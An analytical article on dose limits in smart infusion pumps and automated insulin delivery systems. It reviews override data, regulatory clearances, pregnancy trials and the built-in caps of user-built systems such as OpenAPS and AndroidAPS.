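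A nurse who reaches a hard limit can still bypass it. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021) explains that the nurse can instead program a "basic infusion" outside the drug library. The nurse then enters the rate by hand and the pump has no dose limits to check it against, so hard limits apply only to infusions programmed through the library.

Some pumps also give a *single-step rate change* alert, which appears when a nurse changes the rate of a running infusion by more than a set percentage. The nurse can override it. This alert depends on the rate the patient is already receiving, whereas soft and hard limits are the same for every patient in a clinical area, apart from any adjustment for weight.

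### How nurses respond

Souza and colleagues analysed data from 2014 to 2020 on 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions. Nurses used the library for 96% of them. The figures below are mostly averages over 99 data sets. A "good catch" is an alert after which, according to the pump's records, the nurse did not go ahead with the original entry.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 library infusions | Override rate | Share of all good catches |
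|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Single-step rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | No override possible | 68.0% |

Hard limits produced about 7% of the alerts and 68% of the good catches. This is weak evidence for hard limits, because nobody can override them, so every hard-limit event counts as a good catch by definition. An event counts even if the dose was right for the patient, and apparently even if the nurse then gave the same dose in basic mode.

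The more informative number is how often nurses changed course when they could have overridden the alert. In the pooled counts, they did so about 136,000 times in 3.8 million alerts (3.6%), or roughly once every 97 infusions. The headline figure of one good catch for every 34.5 infusions also includes the hard limits.

All seven researchers work for Baxter, a pump maker, and the data come from a single pump platform. The records lack the drug, the patient's condition and the nurse's reason, so they cannot show whether an override was appropriate. A 93% override rate could mean that nurses were dismissing warnings without reading them, or that the limits were too tight and nurses were right nearly every time. Souza and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, since many alerts come from expected changes in dose.

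A smaller study, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019), looked more closely at what the limits stopped in about 370,000 infusion starts in one newborn intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. Nurses tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times, and the pump forced them to cancel each time. Some of these entries were 7 to 29 times the maximum.

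The researchers reviewed 20 of the hard stops by hand and found 15 true discrepancies. The wider data included decimal errors, confusion between two drugs running at once, and attempts to give a single large dose through the continuous-infusion setting. In the other five, nurses had probably entered a high rate to fill the tubing faster, which they did when a patient needed the drug urgently. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a good share of hard-limit events are not dosing errors.

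In the same unit, nurses overrode 8,075 of the 10,168 soft-maximum alerts, or 79%. They responded to the other 2,093 by cancelling or reprogramming the infusion. These responses are more likely to have prevented errors than the hard stops are, because the nurse could have continued and chose not to.

### The same label, different events

How often a hard limit stops someone depends heavily on where the hospital sets it. The newborn unit had fewer than one hard-limit event per 1,000 infusions, against about 25 per 1,000 library infusions in the Baxter data. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,589 hard-limit blocks in a Bogotá hospital during 2023, which works out at nearly 240 per 1,000 library infusions. The patients, drugs and counting methods differ, and one infusion can produce several blocks.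 Still, it is unlikely that nurses in Bogotá made dangerous errors hundreds of times as often as those in the newborn unit.

The individual entries support the same conclusion. Bogotá's hard maximum for noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked entries ranged from 0.9 to 280. The entry of 280 was 350 times the maximum and must be a slip, but 0.9 could easily be a deliberate dose for a very sick patient. For fentanyl, the blocked entries ranged from just above the maximum to 2.4 times it, so none of them looks like a misplaced decimal point in an ordinary dose. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues treat the blocks as prevented errors, which seems too generous.

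### Too tight in either direction

When a soft limit is too tight, people learn to dismiss its alerts. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is a real error and the limit catches it. If the limit also flags 30% of correct entries, the nurse sees about 300 false alarms for each true one. If it flags 1% of them, the nurse sees about 10. A looser limit can make patients safer, as long as it still catches the errors that matter. People could form the same habit with any warning they see often and usually dismiss, including an AI assistant's requests for confirmation.

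The false alarms were also unevenly distributed among patients. In the newborn unit, a single patient accounted for 75% of one month's alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. Repeated alerts were concentrated among patients who needed much more than the usual dose, most often babies near the end of life whose doctors had greatly increased their painkillers and sedatives. Melton and colleagues worry that nurses are especially likely to miss a true error in these patients. They also note that the pumps could not account for such individual situations.

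When a hard limit is too tight, staff bypass the drug library and lose all its other checks as well. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review of the field, describes a hospital where some departments bypassed the library 34% of the time. Staff investigated, found that some limits were far too restrictive, and revised them.

The Bogotá units also ran 34% of infusions in basic mode, but that was the library's first year, and the figures don't show how many nurses switched to basic mode because of a limit. In the newborn unit, where basic mode accounted for 13% of infusions, nurses said they used it because the library didn't list many of the fluids they needed. A hospital where nurses often bypass the library should find out why before it loosens any limits.

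### What a group limit misses

A limit can also be too loose for a patient whose normal dose is low. The alert appears only when the programmed dose exceeds the limit, so a slip that multiplies a low dose may not trigger it. With a fentanyl limit of 2.2, doubling a dose of 2 gives 4 and sets off the alert. Doubling a dose of 0.5 gives 1, which does not set it off, even though the baby is getting twice the intended amount.

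Kuitunen and colleagues tested their limits before putting them into use. They set each soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. None of the 32 correct entries caused an alert. All 32 tenfold errors caused one, but only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors did. When they swapped the rates of two drugs, the pumps gave an alert in 24% of cases, because the wrong rate was often an acceptable one for that drug.

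The rate-change alert fills part of this gap. It compares the new rate with the patient's current rate, which is a simple form of individual calibration, so it can catch a doubling at any dose. But nurses raise and lower rates on purpose all day, and in the Baxter data this alert was the most common and the one they most often overrode. It also can't work when an infusion first starts, because there is no earlier rate to compare with.

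### Choosing between hard and soft

*Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* describes the usual principle that hard limits apply where a dose would be toxic or likely to cause harm, while soft limits leave room for clinical judgement. Kuitunen and colleagues chose only soft limits because intensive care patients sometimes need doses above the usual maximum.

There is reasonable evidence that soft limits alone are too weak. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of pumps from 2002 that had no hard limits. The pumps prevented several life-threatening events, but the researchers could not show a significant fall in serious errors, and nurses frequently overrode the warnings. *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010), a study in a simulated ward, found that smart pumps may reduce errors when the hospital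 adds bar-code checks or uses only hard limits.

Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, compared records from five hospitals before and after they added hard maximums for drugs that raise blood pressure. The share of "effective" alerts rose from 23% to 37%. Some of that rise is probably automatic, because users cannot override a hard limit. Among entries that exceeded the soft limit, the average excess fell from 188% to 95%. Other changes during the same period could have contributed to these results, and the comparison does not show whether any patient went without a dose they needed.

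These results support a hard limit well above the range that patients use and a soft limit closer to it. For fentanyl in Helsinki, the usual doses run from 0.5 to 2, so a dose entered ten times too high is always at least 5. A hard limit of 4 would stop every such error and still allow up to twice the highest usual dose. If the largest legitimate dose were more than ten times the smallest, no single limit could stop every tenfold error and still allow every legitimate dose.

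The wording of a warning matters too. A pump calculates the volume to deliver from the dose and concentration, so if a nurse enters half the true concentration, the patient gets double the dose. The same happens when U200 insulin is used in a pump set for U100. The alert for this mistake is a "low concentration" warning, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* points out that a nurse may override it, thinking it is harmless. A soft limit relies on the nurse to judge the risk, and this wording makes that harder. The Joint Commission suggests that hospitals consider a hard stop instead.

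### Four remedies

Hospitals can use their own override data to reset limits. *Optimizing smart pump technology by increasing critical safety alerts* (2015) describes how Carolinas HealthCare System plotted its alerts, identified the drugs that produced the least meaningful ones, and revised their limits. In the newborn unit, morphine often set off alerts at 20% above the soft limit, and a third of all alerts were for doses that were too low, which Melton and colleagues considered unlikely to prevent much harm. Both are obvious places to start. But frequent overriding shows only what nurses do. If a ward routinely gives too much of a drug, a limit based on its overrides will allow those doses without an alert, so someone has to check what happened to the patients.

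Requiring a second person's confirmation is a stronger barrier. One trial tested this on doctors who ordered the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that is dangerous to combine with it. HCPLive reports that one group of doctors had to call the pharmacy to go ahead, while the other saw a warning they could easily override. The first group dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, and the second after 13.5%. But the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients of doctors in the first group had waited for a drug they needed. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

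Routine double-checks by nurses have weaker support. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that nurses do between about half and nearly all of the checks policy requires. Often no second nurse is free, or the first nurse tells the second what to expect, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. There is not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Zhao and colleagues advise hospitals to require double-checks only in higher-risk situations. For pumps, that could mean only entries far above a soft limit.

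The Baxter data don't include nurses' reasons. Requiring a reason, such as "end-of-life care" or "filling the tubing", would let a hospital tell a bad limit from a bad entry, but recording it takes time. At the average alert rates and a typical volume of about 220 infusions a day, an institution would collect more than 60 reasons daily, and people who type that many soon enter whatever is quickest. Requiring reasons makes more sense after a hospital has cut its false alarms.

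Setting different limits for different patient groups prevents some false alarms. Pump libraries can hold separate limits for newborns, cancer patients or intensive care, much as some open-source insulin software has different caps for different types of patient. The Joint Commission warns that staff must check the profile when a patient moves to another unit, since the old limits may not suit the new setting.

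A group limit still doesn't work for a baby near the end of life who needs a dose far above the range for other newborns. A doctor and a pharmacist could approve the higher dose and move the soft limit to just above it. The pump would then give no warning at the approved dose but would still give one if someone entered ten times as much.

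## Commercial insulin systems: which limits can be changed, and on what evidence

Hospitals choose the limits on their infusion pumps and can revise them when alert records suggest a problem. With an automated insulin system, the manufacturer decides which settings exist and the range of each, and the wearer and clinician can only choose values within those ranges.

The most important setting is the glucose target, the level toward which the software doses. Actual glucose is usually well above the target, because food raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it. A lower target makes the software give more insulin. The lowest available target is therefore a population limit, although it does not cap the size of any one dose.

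### Five systems compared

The table draws on the July 2026 comparison by ADCES. Active insulin time is how long the software counts a dose as still working, and a shorter time makes it give more insulin sooner. The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose.

| System | Glucose targets (mg/dL) | Other settings that affect automated dosing | Can the user override a suggested dose? |
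|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | Active insulin time | No |
| Omnipod 5 | 100 to 150, in steps of 10 | None | Yes |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Fixed range of 112.5 to 160, or 112.5 to 120 in sleep mode | Basal rates, correction factor | Yes |
| twiist | Any range between 87 and 180 | Basal rates, maximum basal rate | Yes |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | None | No, and the user cannot give a bolus by hand |

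Where users can override the calculated dose, ADCES advises against it in most cases. The dose calculator has already subtracted the extra insulin the software gave earlier, so a user who adds it back may get too much.

Users of these systems can reduce their insulin more easily than they can increase it. Four systems have a temporary exercise setting with a higher target, and iLet users can pause delivery. Only two have a temporary setting with a lower target. Tandem pumps have a sleep mode, and the twiist has a pre-meal setting that can go as low as 67 mg/dL for up to an hour.

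The iLet and the twiist differ most. The iLet starts from the wearer's weight and works out doses from glucose patterns. Before eating, the user tells it whether the meal is usual-sized, larger or smaller for that time of day. ADCES recommends that users space meals at least four hours apart during the first week and eat mostly usual-sized ones, so that the software can learn. This design assumes that software can learn a person's needs better than the person can specify them, and that the person eats regularly enough for it to do so.

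The twiist, whose software comes from an app that people with diabetes built for themselves, requires much more from the user. The user programs basal rates, counts carbohydrate and can enter how long each meal will take to absorb, from 30 minutes to 8 hours. The software targets the middle of the chosen range, so a range of 90 to 100 gives a target of 95, which is lower than the standard target on any of the other four systems. ADCES recommends a maximum basal rate of five times the highest programmed rate, which is 10 units an hour for someone who programs 2. The design relies on users and their clinicians to know these numbers and notice when they are out of date.

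Both assumptions fail for some people. An iLet user who needs a glucose target of 100 mg/dL cannot set it. A twiist user who enters too high a basal rate also raises the recommended ceiling, and the software uses the wrong rate until somebody notices.

Some evidence suggests that asking less of users can work well. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, a review, describes a trial of the iLet in 165 children and adolescents, in which those on the system gained 10 percentage points of time in range over standard care. It also describes a randomized trial of the MiniMed 780G in adolescents. Those who chose from three fixed carbohydrate amounts spent 73.5% of the time in range, compared with 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrate, a difference of nearly 100 minutes a day. The gap is probably smaller for adolescents who would count badly, or not at all, outside a trial.

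### How the Omnipod 5 target went from 110 to 100

Until December 2025, the lowest glucose target on the Omnipod 5 was 110 mg/dL. The manufacturer, Insulet, applied to add a target of 100 mg/dL, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared the change on 3 December (K251779). Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option* reported that the US release was planned for the first half of 2026.

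Insulet had to show that the new version was "substantially equivalent" to the one already on sale. It relied on simulated patients and the records of existing users, and ran no new clinical trial. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, describes the method.

Insulet used data from the Omnipod 5's original trial and other clinical data to build 125 "digital twins", computer models of people with type 1 diabetes aged 2 to 70. It calibrated them with records from real users whose glucose targets were 110 or 120 mg/dL. It then used the twins to predict outcomes at a target of 130 and compared the predictions with real users' results at that target. Time in range was 5.9 percentage points lower at 130 than at 110 in the simulation and 5.6 points lower among real users. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.6 points lower in the simulation and 0.4 points lower among real users.

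None of these differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the twins were accurate. The match was poorest for time below 70, which matters most for safety. The twins overestimated the target's effect on it. If they also do so for targets below 110, the forecast for 100 predicts too many extra lows and is therefore cautious. But Insulet tested the twins on a higher target, and the decision was about a lower one, where a mistake causes hypoglycemia.

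For the main simulation, Insulet ran each twin through 72 scenarios of 12 hours with the target at 100, for a total of 9,000 runs. The scenarios combined three levels of insulin therapy (correct, too strong and too weak for the person), four starting glucose levels, three meal sizes and two delays before the person ate sugar to treat a low.

Insulet also used records from 32,332 people who had used targets of 110, 120 or 130, covering an average of 568 days. It fitted a regression model to the outcomes at those three targets and extrapolated to a target of 100.

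| Share of time | Real users at 110 | Simulated at 100 | Extrapolated to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–180 mg/dL | 63.4% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 35.1% | 32.3% | 32.0% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.5% | Not given |
| Below 70 mg/dL, children | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

In the simulation, the lower target gave the average user about 36 more minutes in range each day and about 4 more minutes below 70 mg/dL, including roughly 3 below 54. This looks like a good trade-off for most adults. Children already spent more time below 70, and their increase was larger, from about 27 minutes a day to 35, though their time below 54 stayed at 0.4%.

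The agreement between the two methods adds only limited support, because both relied on records from Omnipod 5 users at the same few targets. The regression also assumes that the trend from 130 down to 110 continues to 100. If lows increase faster than that trend below 110, the regression underestimates them at 100. The main comparison is between simulated people at 100 and real people at 110, so any error in the simulation can't be separated from the effect of the target.

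A more serious gap in the simulation is that, in every scenario with a low, the simulated person ate sugar after 15 or 30 minutes. Severe hypoglycemia happens largely when nobody treats the low promptly, for example because a child sleeps through the alarm. The scenarios also didn't vary exercise or illness, and they couldn't show how people would change their behaviour at a lower target, such as by eating more to prevent lows. A simulation can estimate the average effect of a small change quite well, but it is weak evidence about rare events and unusual people.

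### A later trial of the lower target

Some evidence from real users came on 29 June 2026, when the FDA (2026) cleared a successor, the Omnipod 6 algorithm, based on a trial called STRIVE. Its 132 participants, aged 2 to 70, used the new software with a target of 100 mg/dL for four weeks and the Omnipod 5 with a target of 110 mg/dL for another four, in random order. The decision summary, again from Innolitics, reports that time in range was 73% with the new system and 70% with the old. Time below 70 mg/dL was 2.02% with the new system and 1.66% with the old. Average glucose with the 110 target was 158 mg/dL, so actual glucose can be far from the target.

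These differences are close to what Insulet had predicted for the Omnipod 5. But STRIVE changed the software and the target together, and no participant used the Omnipod 5 with a target of 100, so the study can't show the effect of the target alone.

Among participants with type 1 diabetes, time below 70 mg/dL rose from 2.45% to 2.78% in children under 6, and from 2.01% to 2.67% in those aged 6 to 13. The increase was about 10 minutes a day for the older children, compared with 3 for people aged 14 and over. The difference between age groups was not statistically significant, but the groups were small and the direction of the difference matches the simulation. A family with a young child has reason to start at a target of 110 mg/dL and review a few weeks of readings before going lower.

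The trial's standard for safety was also lenient. The new system could pass if it added less than 3 percentage points to time below 70, or 43 minutes a day, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. It could have passed even if average time below 70 exceeded 4%, the usual recommended maximum. The actual increase was about 5 minutes a day. For the two measures of low glucose, the analysts replaced values above the 90th percentile with the 90th-percentile value. This keeps a few extreme results from dominating the average, but it hides how badly the worst-affected people did. That information matters when deciding whether to change one person's limit, because that person may be among the worst affected.

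The Omnipod 6 adapts to how often its wearer gives boluses, up to a fixed cap. In the last part of STRIVE, participants aimed for no more than three boluses a day, so the software had to supply more of the insulin. It tracked this with a "split factor", apparently the share of daily insulin it plans to deliver automatically, which cannot exceed 75%. Over roughly the last nine days, 21 of 128 participants (about one in six) reached this population limit at least once, which stopped the software from adapting further. There were no severe lows.

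### Staying in automated mode at the delivery limit

The December 2025 clearance also changed how the Omnipod 5 responds to prolonged delivery at its upper or lower bound. Previously, the system alerted the user after one hour and switched to manual mode. Now it alerts the user after two hours and stays in automated mode after the user acknowledges the alert. According to ADCES, after prolonged maximum delivery, the system prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause of the high glucose.

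Under the old rule, people with high insulin needs lost automation when they needed the most insulin. But long delivery at the maximum can also mean that the sensor is reading too high. Suppose the software's basal rate for a user is 1 unit an hour and its ceiling is 4. With a faulty sensor, one more hour before the alert could mean 3 units the user doesn't need, enough to cause a serious low in someone sensitive to insulin. Insulet described the change as an improvement to the user experience. The glucose results in the decision summary concern the target, and the evidence given for the alert is software testing.

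The MiniMed 780G is more conservative. At a delivery limit, it may switch to a fixed basal rate with no automatic corrections, and it returns to manual mode unless the user enters a blood glucose reading in time. The reading provides a check on the sensor before the system resumes full dosing, but the user has to prick a finger to get it, possibly in the middle of the night.

### Two targets in the same people

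*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports Medtronic's test of two glucose targets in 157 people aged 14 to 75. After a run-in of about two weeks without automatic corrections, each participant used the full system for about 90 days, half of that time with a target of 100 and half with 120.

Time in range rose from 68.8% in the run-in to 74.5% over the whole study period, and was 75.4% at the lower target. If the two halves of the study period are weighted equally, time in range at the target of 120 was about 73.6%, so the lower target added about 1.8 points, or 26 minutes a day.

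Each person in the MiniMed trial used both targets, so differences between people can't explain the result. In an earlier study that Carlson and colleagues cite, time in range was 72% for 51 people with a target of 100 and 65% for 23 people with a target of 120. Those groups were made up of different people, so some of that much larger gap may come from who used which target. But the MiniMed trial was not randomized and had no control group, so growing experience with the system could have affected its results.

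The lower target also did not help everyone. Over both periods, 69% of participants spent more than 70% of the time in range, compared with 75% at the lower target alone. But the share who met that goal and also kept their lows within recommended limits was 60% in both cases. Some people probably gained time in range but exceeded the limit for lows. To find out whether the lower target helps a particular patient, a clinician could repeat the trial's design with that patient, using each target for a few weeks and comparing both highs and lows.

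Active insulin time seemed to matter as much as the target. At a target of 100, people who set it to 2 hours spent 78.8% of their time in range, compared with 70.6% for those who set it above 4 hours. But the second group had only four people, and the settings weren't randomly assigned, so this is very weak evidence.

Nobody had a severe low during 14,134 days of full automation, about half of them at the lower target. A rule of thumb is that after n days without an event, the true daily rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 7,000 days, that is one severe low per person every six and a half years, or more than 150 a year among 1,000 users. The researchers also excluded people who had recently had certain severe lows or could not feel their glucose falling, and every participant had a caregiver in the building at night. The result is therefore weak evidence of safety for someone with poor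 warning symptoms who lives alone.

A target of 100 mg/dL also has different effects on different systems. A 20 mg/dL difference in target was associated with a difference in time in range of about 2 percentage points here, but 5.6 points among real Omnipod 5 users. A person who did well at 100 on one system may therefore not do as well at 100 on another.

### Pregnancy: when the ordinary target is too high

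During pregnancy, doctors want glebucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL more than 70% of the time, and below that range less than 4% of the time. Insulin needs typically double or triple in the second and third trimesters, according to *Use of Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System during Pregnancy*. Control-IQ's lowest target is 112.5 mg/dL, and its ordinary range extends to 160, which is above the pregnancy range.

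*Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025) reports the CIRCUIT trial of Control-IQ. Researchers at 14 centres in Canada and Australia randomly assigned 91 pregnant women to use Control-IQ or continue their existing insulin treatment. Both groups wore glucose sensors. Between weeks 16 and 34 of pregnancy, women on Control-IQ spent 65.4% of the time in the target glucose range for pregnancy, compared with 50.3% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 15.6), or three hours a day.

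On 24 April 2026 the FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for use in pregnancy. Tandem had not changed the software or lowered the target. The decision summary in Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* explains how women and their clinicians worked within the existing settings:

- They kept the pump in sleep mode, with its narrower range of 112.5 to 120, for 84% of the time. Sleep mode also turns off automatic correction boluses, so the women gave up one form of automation to get a lower range.
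- They set total basal insulin to at least the average of the previous one or two weeks, and after week 20 to 20% more than that average.
- They set the correction factor to 1,620 divided by the daily insulin total, or stronger. A strong setting has a low number, because the software then gives more insulin for the same high reading.
- They considered a carbohydrate ratio of 400 divided by the daily total, or stronger (again a lower number), and took meal boluses earlier as pregnancy went on, up to 45 minutes before eating in the third trimester.

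When a woman's daily insulin rises from 50 to 100 units, the second-last formula lowers her correction factor from 32 to 16 mg/dL per unit. The last formula lowers her carbohydrate ratio from 8 to 4 grams per unit, so a meal with 40 grams of carbohydrate calls for 10 units instead of 5. These changes are large, but they are ordinary adjustments within the permitted range, and her own recent records determine them.

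CIRCUIT is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it measured outcomes in women using the system. But it compared Control-IQ with standard care, not with a lower target, so it doesn't show that 112.5 is low enough. In the FDA's analysis, women on the system still spent 31.6% of the time above 140, when the goal is under 25%. They also had a lot of support. They averaged 19 clinic contacts each, the same as the standard-care group, and had 60 unscheduled contacts with the research team in total, compared with 32 in that group. A woman who uses the same pump with fewer appointments may not keep up with her rising insulin needs.

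The trial was too small to compare rare harms. The published paper reports one case of severe hypoglycemia in the Control-IQ group, while the FDA counted none in that group and one in the standard-care group. The FDA excluded nine women who had used the unapproved U200 insulin, six of them in the Control-IQ group, and the two counts may also cover different periods.

Insulet changed the limit for its usual users without a trial. Tandem needed a trial to offer Control-IQ to a new group, pregnant users, even though it did not change the limit. The difference is reasonable, because the new Omnipod 5 target was one step beyond targets that thousands of people had used for more than a year. Existing Control-IQ users could not provide the same kind of evidence about pregnancy, when insulin needs change quickly and high glucose also harms the baby.

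Clinicians don't always wait for such evidence. In *Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop Systems in Pregnancy*, Stathi, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that clinicians use all the commercial systems in pregnancy, although only two, the MiniMed 780G and CamAPS, are licensed for it in Europe. *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* describes how the Cambridge system, on which CamAPS is based, lets users choose a target as low as 80 mg/dL and set it separately for each half-hour.

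### Entering food that nobody eats

A user who can't lower the target or override a dose can still get more insulin by reporting carbohydrate they don't eat. With a ratio of 1 unit for every 10 grams, a false entry of 30 grams adds 3 units to the calculated dose. Glucose comes down if the user was right about needing more insulin. If the user was wrong, no food offsets the extra insulin, and a person whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit could drop by 120 mg/dL.

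False entries also leave meals in the record that never happened, which may lead a clinician to adjust the wrong setting. The iLet's software learns from meal announcements, so ADCES warns users not to announce a meal to bring down high glucose. Doing so disrupts the adaptation and raises the risk of low glucose.

ADCES gives a similar warning about entering extra carbohydrate on the MiniMed 780G, yet researchers have recommended doing so in pregnancy. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)* is the protocol for a randomized trial comparing that system with standard care. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the software could reduce a meal dose even when the woman had set a stronger carbohydrate ratio, so the trial team advised women to enter more carbohydrate than they were eating. Time in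 range over the whole day, the trial's main measure, did not improve significantly, though it improved overnight, with less hypoglycemia. The review suggests two possible reasons: the women already had good glucose control when they joined, and the system's target could not be set below 100 mg/dL.

So the same false entry can be a dangerous habit or part of a supervised treatment plan. Supervision makes it safer, but the software still has the wrong information about what the woman ate. A lower target or an override button would have let her request the same insulin without a false entry.

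In CIRCUIT, women could override the suggested dose and make their ratios as strong as they needed. They entered no false carbohydrates and overrode fewer than 1% of meal boluses. The two trials used different software and enrolled different women, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against the worry that people who can override doses will do so constantly.

Letting users change every setting doesn't entirely stop them from entering fake carbs. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of people using open-source insulin systems, includes a woman who could change all her settings but still added "a few more fake carbs" before her period. She had tried changing her whole profile, and it had not worked. Her algorithm reacted too weakly to a temporary change in her body, and a wider permitted range would not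 have fixed that. The Cambridge system's temporary Boost mode handles this problem better because the software keeps responding to glucose.

Manufacturers could look for false carbohydrate entries in their own data. An entry with no rise in glucose afterwards may be false, although a well-timed bolus for a real meal can look similar. If such entries were concentrated among pregnant women, or in the days before a period, that would be good evidence that the limits are too tight for those users at those times.

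## Insulin systems built by their users

Some people with diabetes wrote their own dosing software rather than wait for a manufacturer to widen the permitted range. They connected it to pumps and sensors already on the market and published the code so that others could use and change it. The best-known systems are OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. The developers built in many limits, even though users could remove every one.

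### Why people built them

OpenAPS founders Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand made their first system from an older pump in December 2014, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. The FDA did not approve Medtronic's automated system until 2016. Users adopted the slogan "#WeAreNotWaiting", and Diabetes Voice lists a decent night's sleep and peace of mind about their children's safety among the things they were unwilling to wait for. Others could not afford a commercial system, or their insurer would not pay for the one they wanted.

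Loop, an iPhone app, followed in 2015. At first it relied on a security weakness in old Medtronic pumps, working only with those that accepted unsecured radio commands. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, estimated that Loop had up to 9,000 users by early 2020, based on orders for the small radio device that links phone and pump.

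Most of these motives have little to do with wanting more insulin than a manufacturer allows. Someone who builds a system so they can sleep has good reason to want strict limits on what it can do overnight.

### The OpenAPS cap

The original OpenAPS algorithm, oref0, cannot give boluses. OpenAPS explains that pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they deliver one, so a fault that kept repeating the command could deliver a lethal dose. Instead, oref0 sets a temporary basal rate for 30 minutes. Repeating that command only extends the same rate. If the software crashes, the pump returns to the programmed rate when the half hour ends.

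The temporary rate cannot exceed the lowest of three numbers: the maximum set on the pump, 3 times the highest basal rate programmed for any time of day, and 4 times the rate programmed for the current time. Suppose a user has a pump maximum of 4.0 units an hour, a highest programmed rate of 1.2 in the morning, and an overnight rate of 0.6. The overnight limit is then 2.4 units an hour, which is 4 times the programmed overnight rate.

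| Bound (units per hour) | Overnight | Morning |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 × highest programmed rate | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 × current programmed rate | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Cap | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Two of the bounds scale with the user's own rates, much like the Omnipod 5's ceiling, so they don't protect against a wrongly programmed rate. If the user enters 6.0 instead of 0.6 for the night, these bounds rise to 18 and 24, and only the pump maximum limits delivery to 4.0. A user who has raised the pump maximum so that it won't restrict delivery loses that protection.

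The developers wanted users to be able to offset any excess insulin by eating. Half an hour at 2.4 units an hour gives this user 0.9 units more than programmed. At 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, 9 grams of sugar would offset that. But users can't eat while asleep, and if the sensor read too high all night, eight hours at the cap would add 14.4 units.

Another setting, the maximum "insulin on board", guards against that. It limits how much extra active insulin the software can build up by raising the basal rate. At the default of zero, the software can cut insulin when it predicts a low and later replace what it withheld, but it cannot give extra insulin for high glucose until the user raises the limit.

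A later algorithm, oref1, does give boluses, in the form of "microboluses" as often as every five minutes after a meal. Before each one, it stops basal delivery long enough to bring glucose back to a safe range even if the user absorbs no more of the meal. It also checks the pump's history and the insulin left in the reservoir for any dose it has not accounted for. Each microbolus is at most a third of the insulin the user needs at that moment, so if two controllers gave a dose at the same time by mistake, the total would be at most two thirds of that need.

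OpenAPS advises new users to stay with oref0 at least until they have "demonstrated its safety to their own satisfaction". This is a weak standard of evidence because the person who wants the looser system also decides when the evidence is good enough.

### Automatic adjustment between 0.7 and 1.2

Insulin needs change from day to day, and a feature called Autosens is designed to adjust for this. It compares actual changes in glucose with those expected from the insulin delivered. It does this for the past 8 hours and the past 24, and uses whichever period makes the user appear more sensitive to insulin. The software then multiplies the basal rate by the resulting ratio and divides the correction factor by it.

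AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* gives the default bounds on this ratio as 0.7 and 1.2. Take a user with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, whose glucose is 100 mg/dL above target:

| Ratio | Basal rate (units per hour) | Correction factor (mg/dL per unit) | Correction needed (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 57 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 33 | 3.0 |

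The bounds keep a run of unusual readings from moving doses too far from the user's own settings. The software can cut insulin by up to 30% but raise it by only 20%. This is sensible because one day is a small sample and too much insulin does harm faster than too little. But if a fever raises someone's insulin needs by half, the software covers less than half of the increase, and the user has to supply the rest by hand or change the bounds in the advanced settings.

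A companion feature, Autotune, slowly adjusts the programmed settings using weeks of records. The basal cap is partly a multiple of those settings, so if they drift upward, the cap rises too.

### Hard caps and staged features in AndroidAPS

AndroidAPS runs the OpenAPS algorithms on an Android phone and adds fixed caps, which vary by type of patient but do not depend on the user's programmed rates.

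| Patient type | Maximum basal rate (units per hour) | Maximum active insulin with microboluses (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 7 |
| Teenager | 5 | 13 |
| Adult | 10 | 22 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 30 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 70 |

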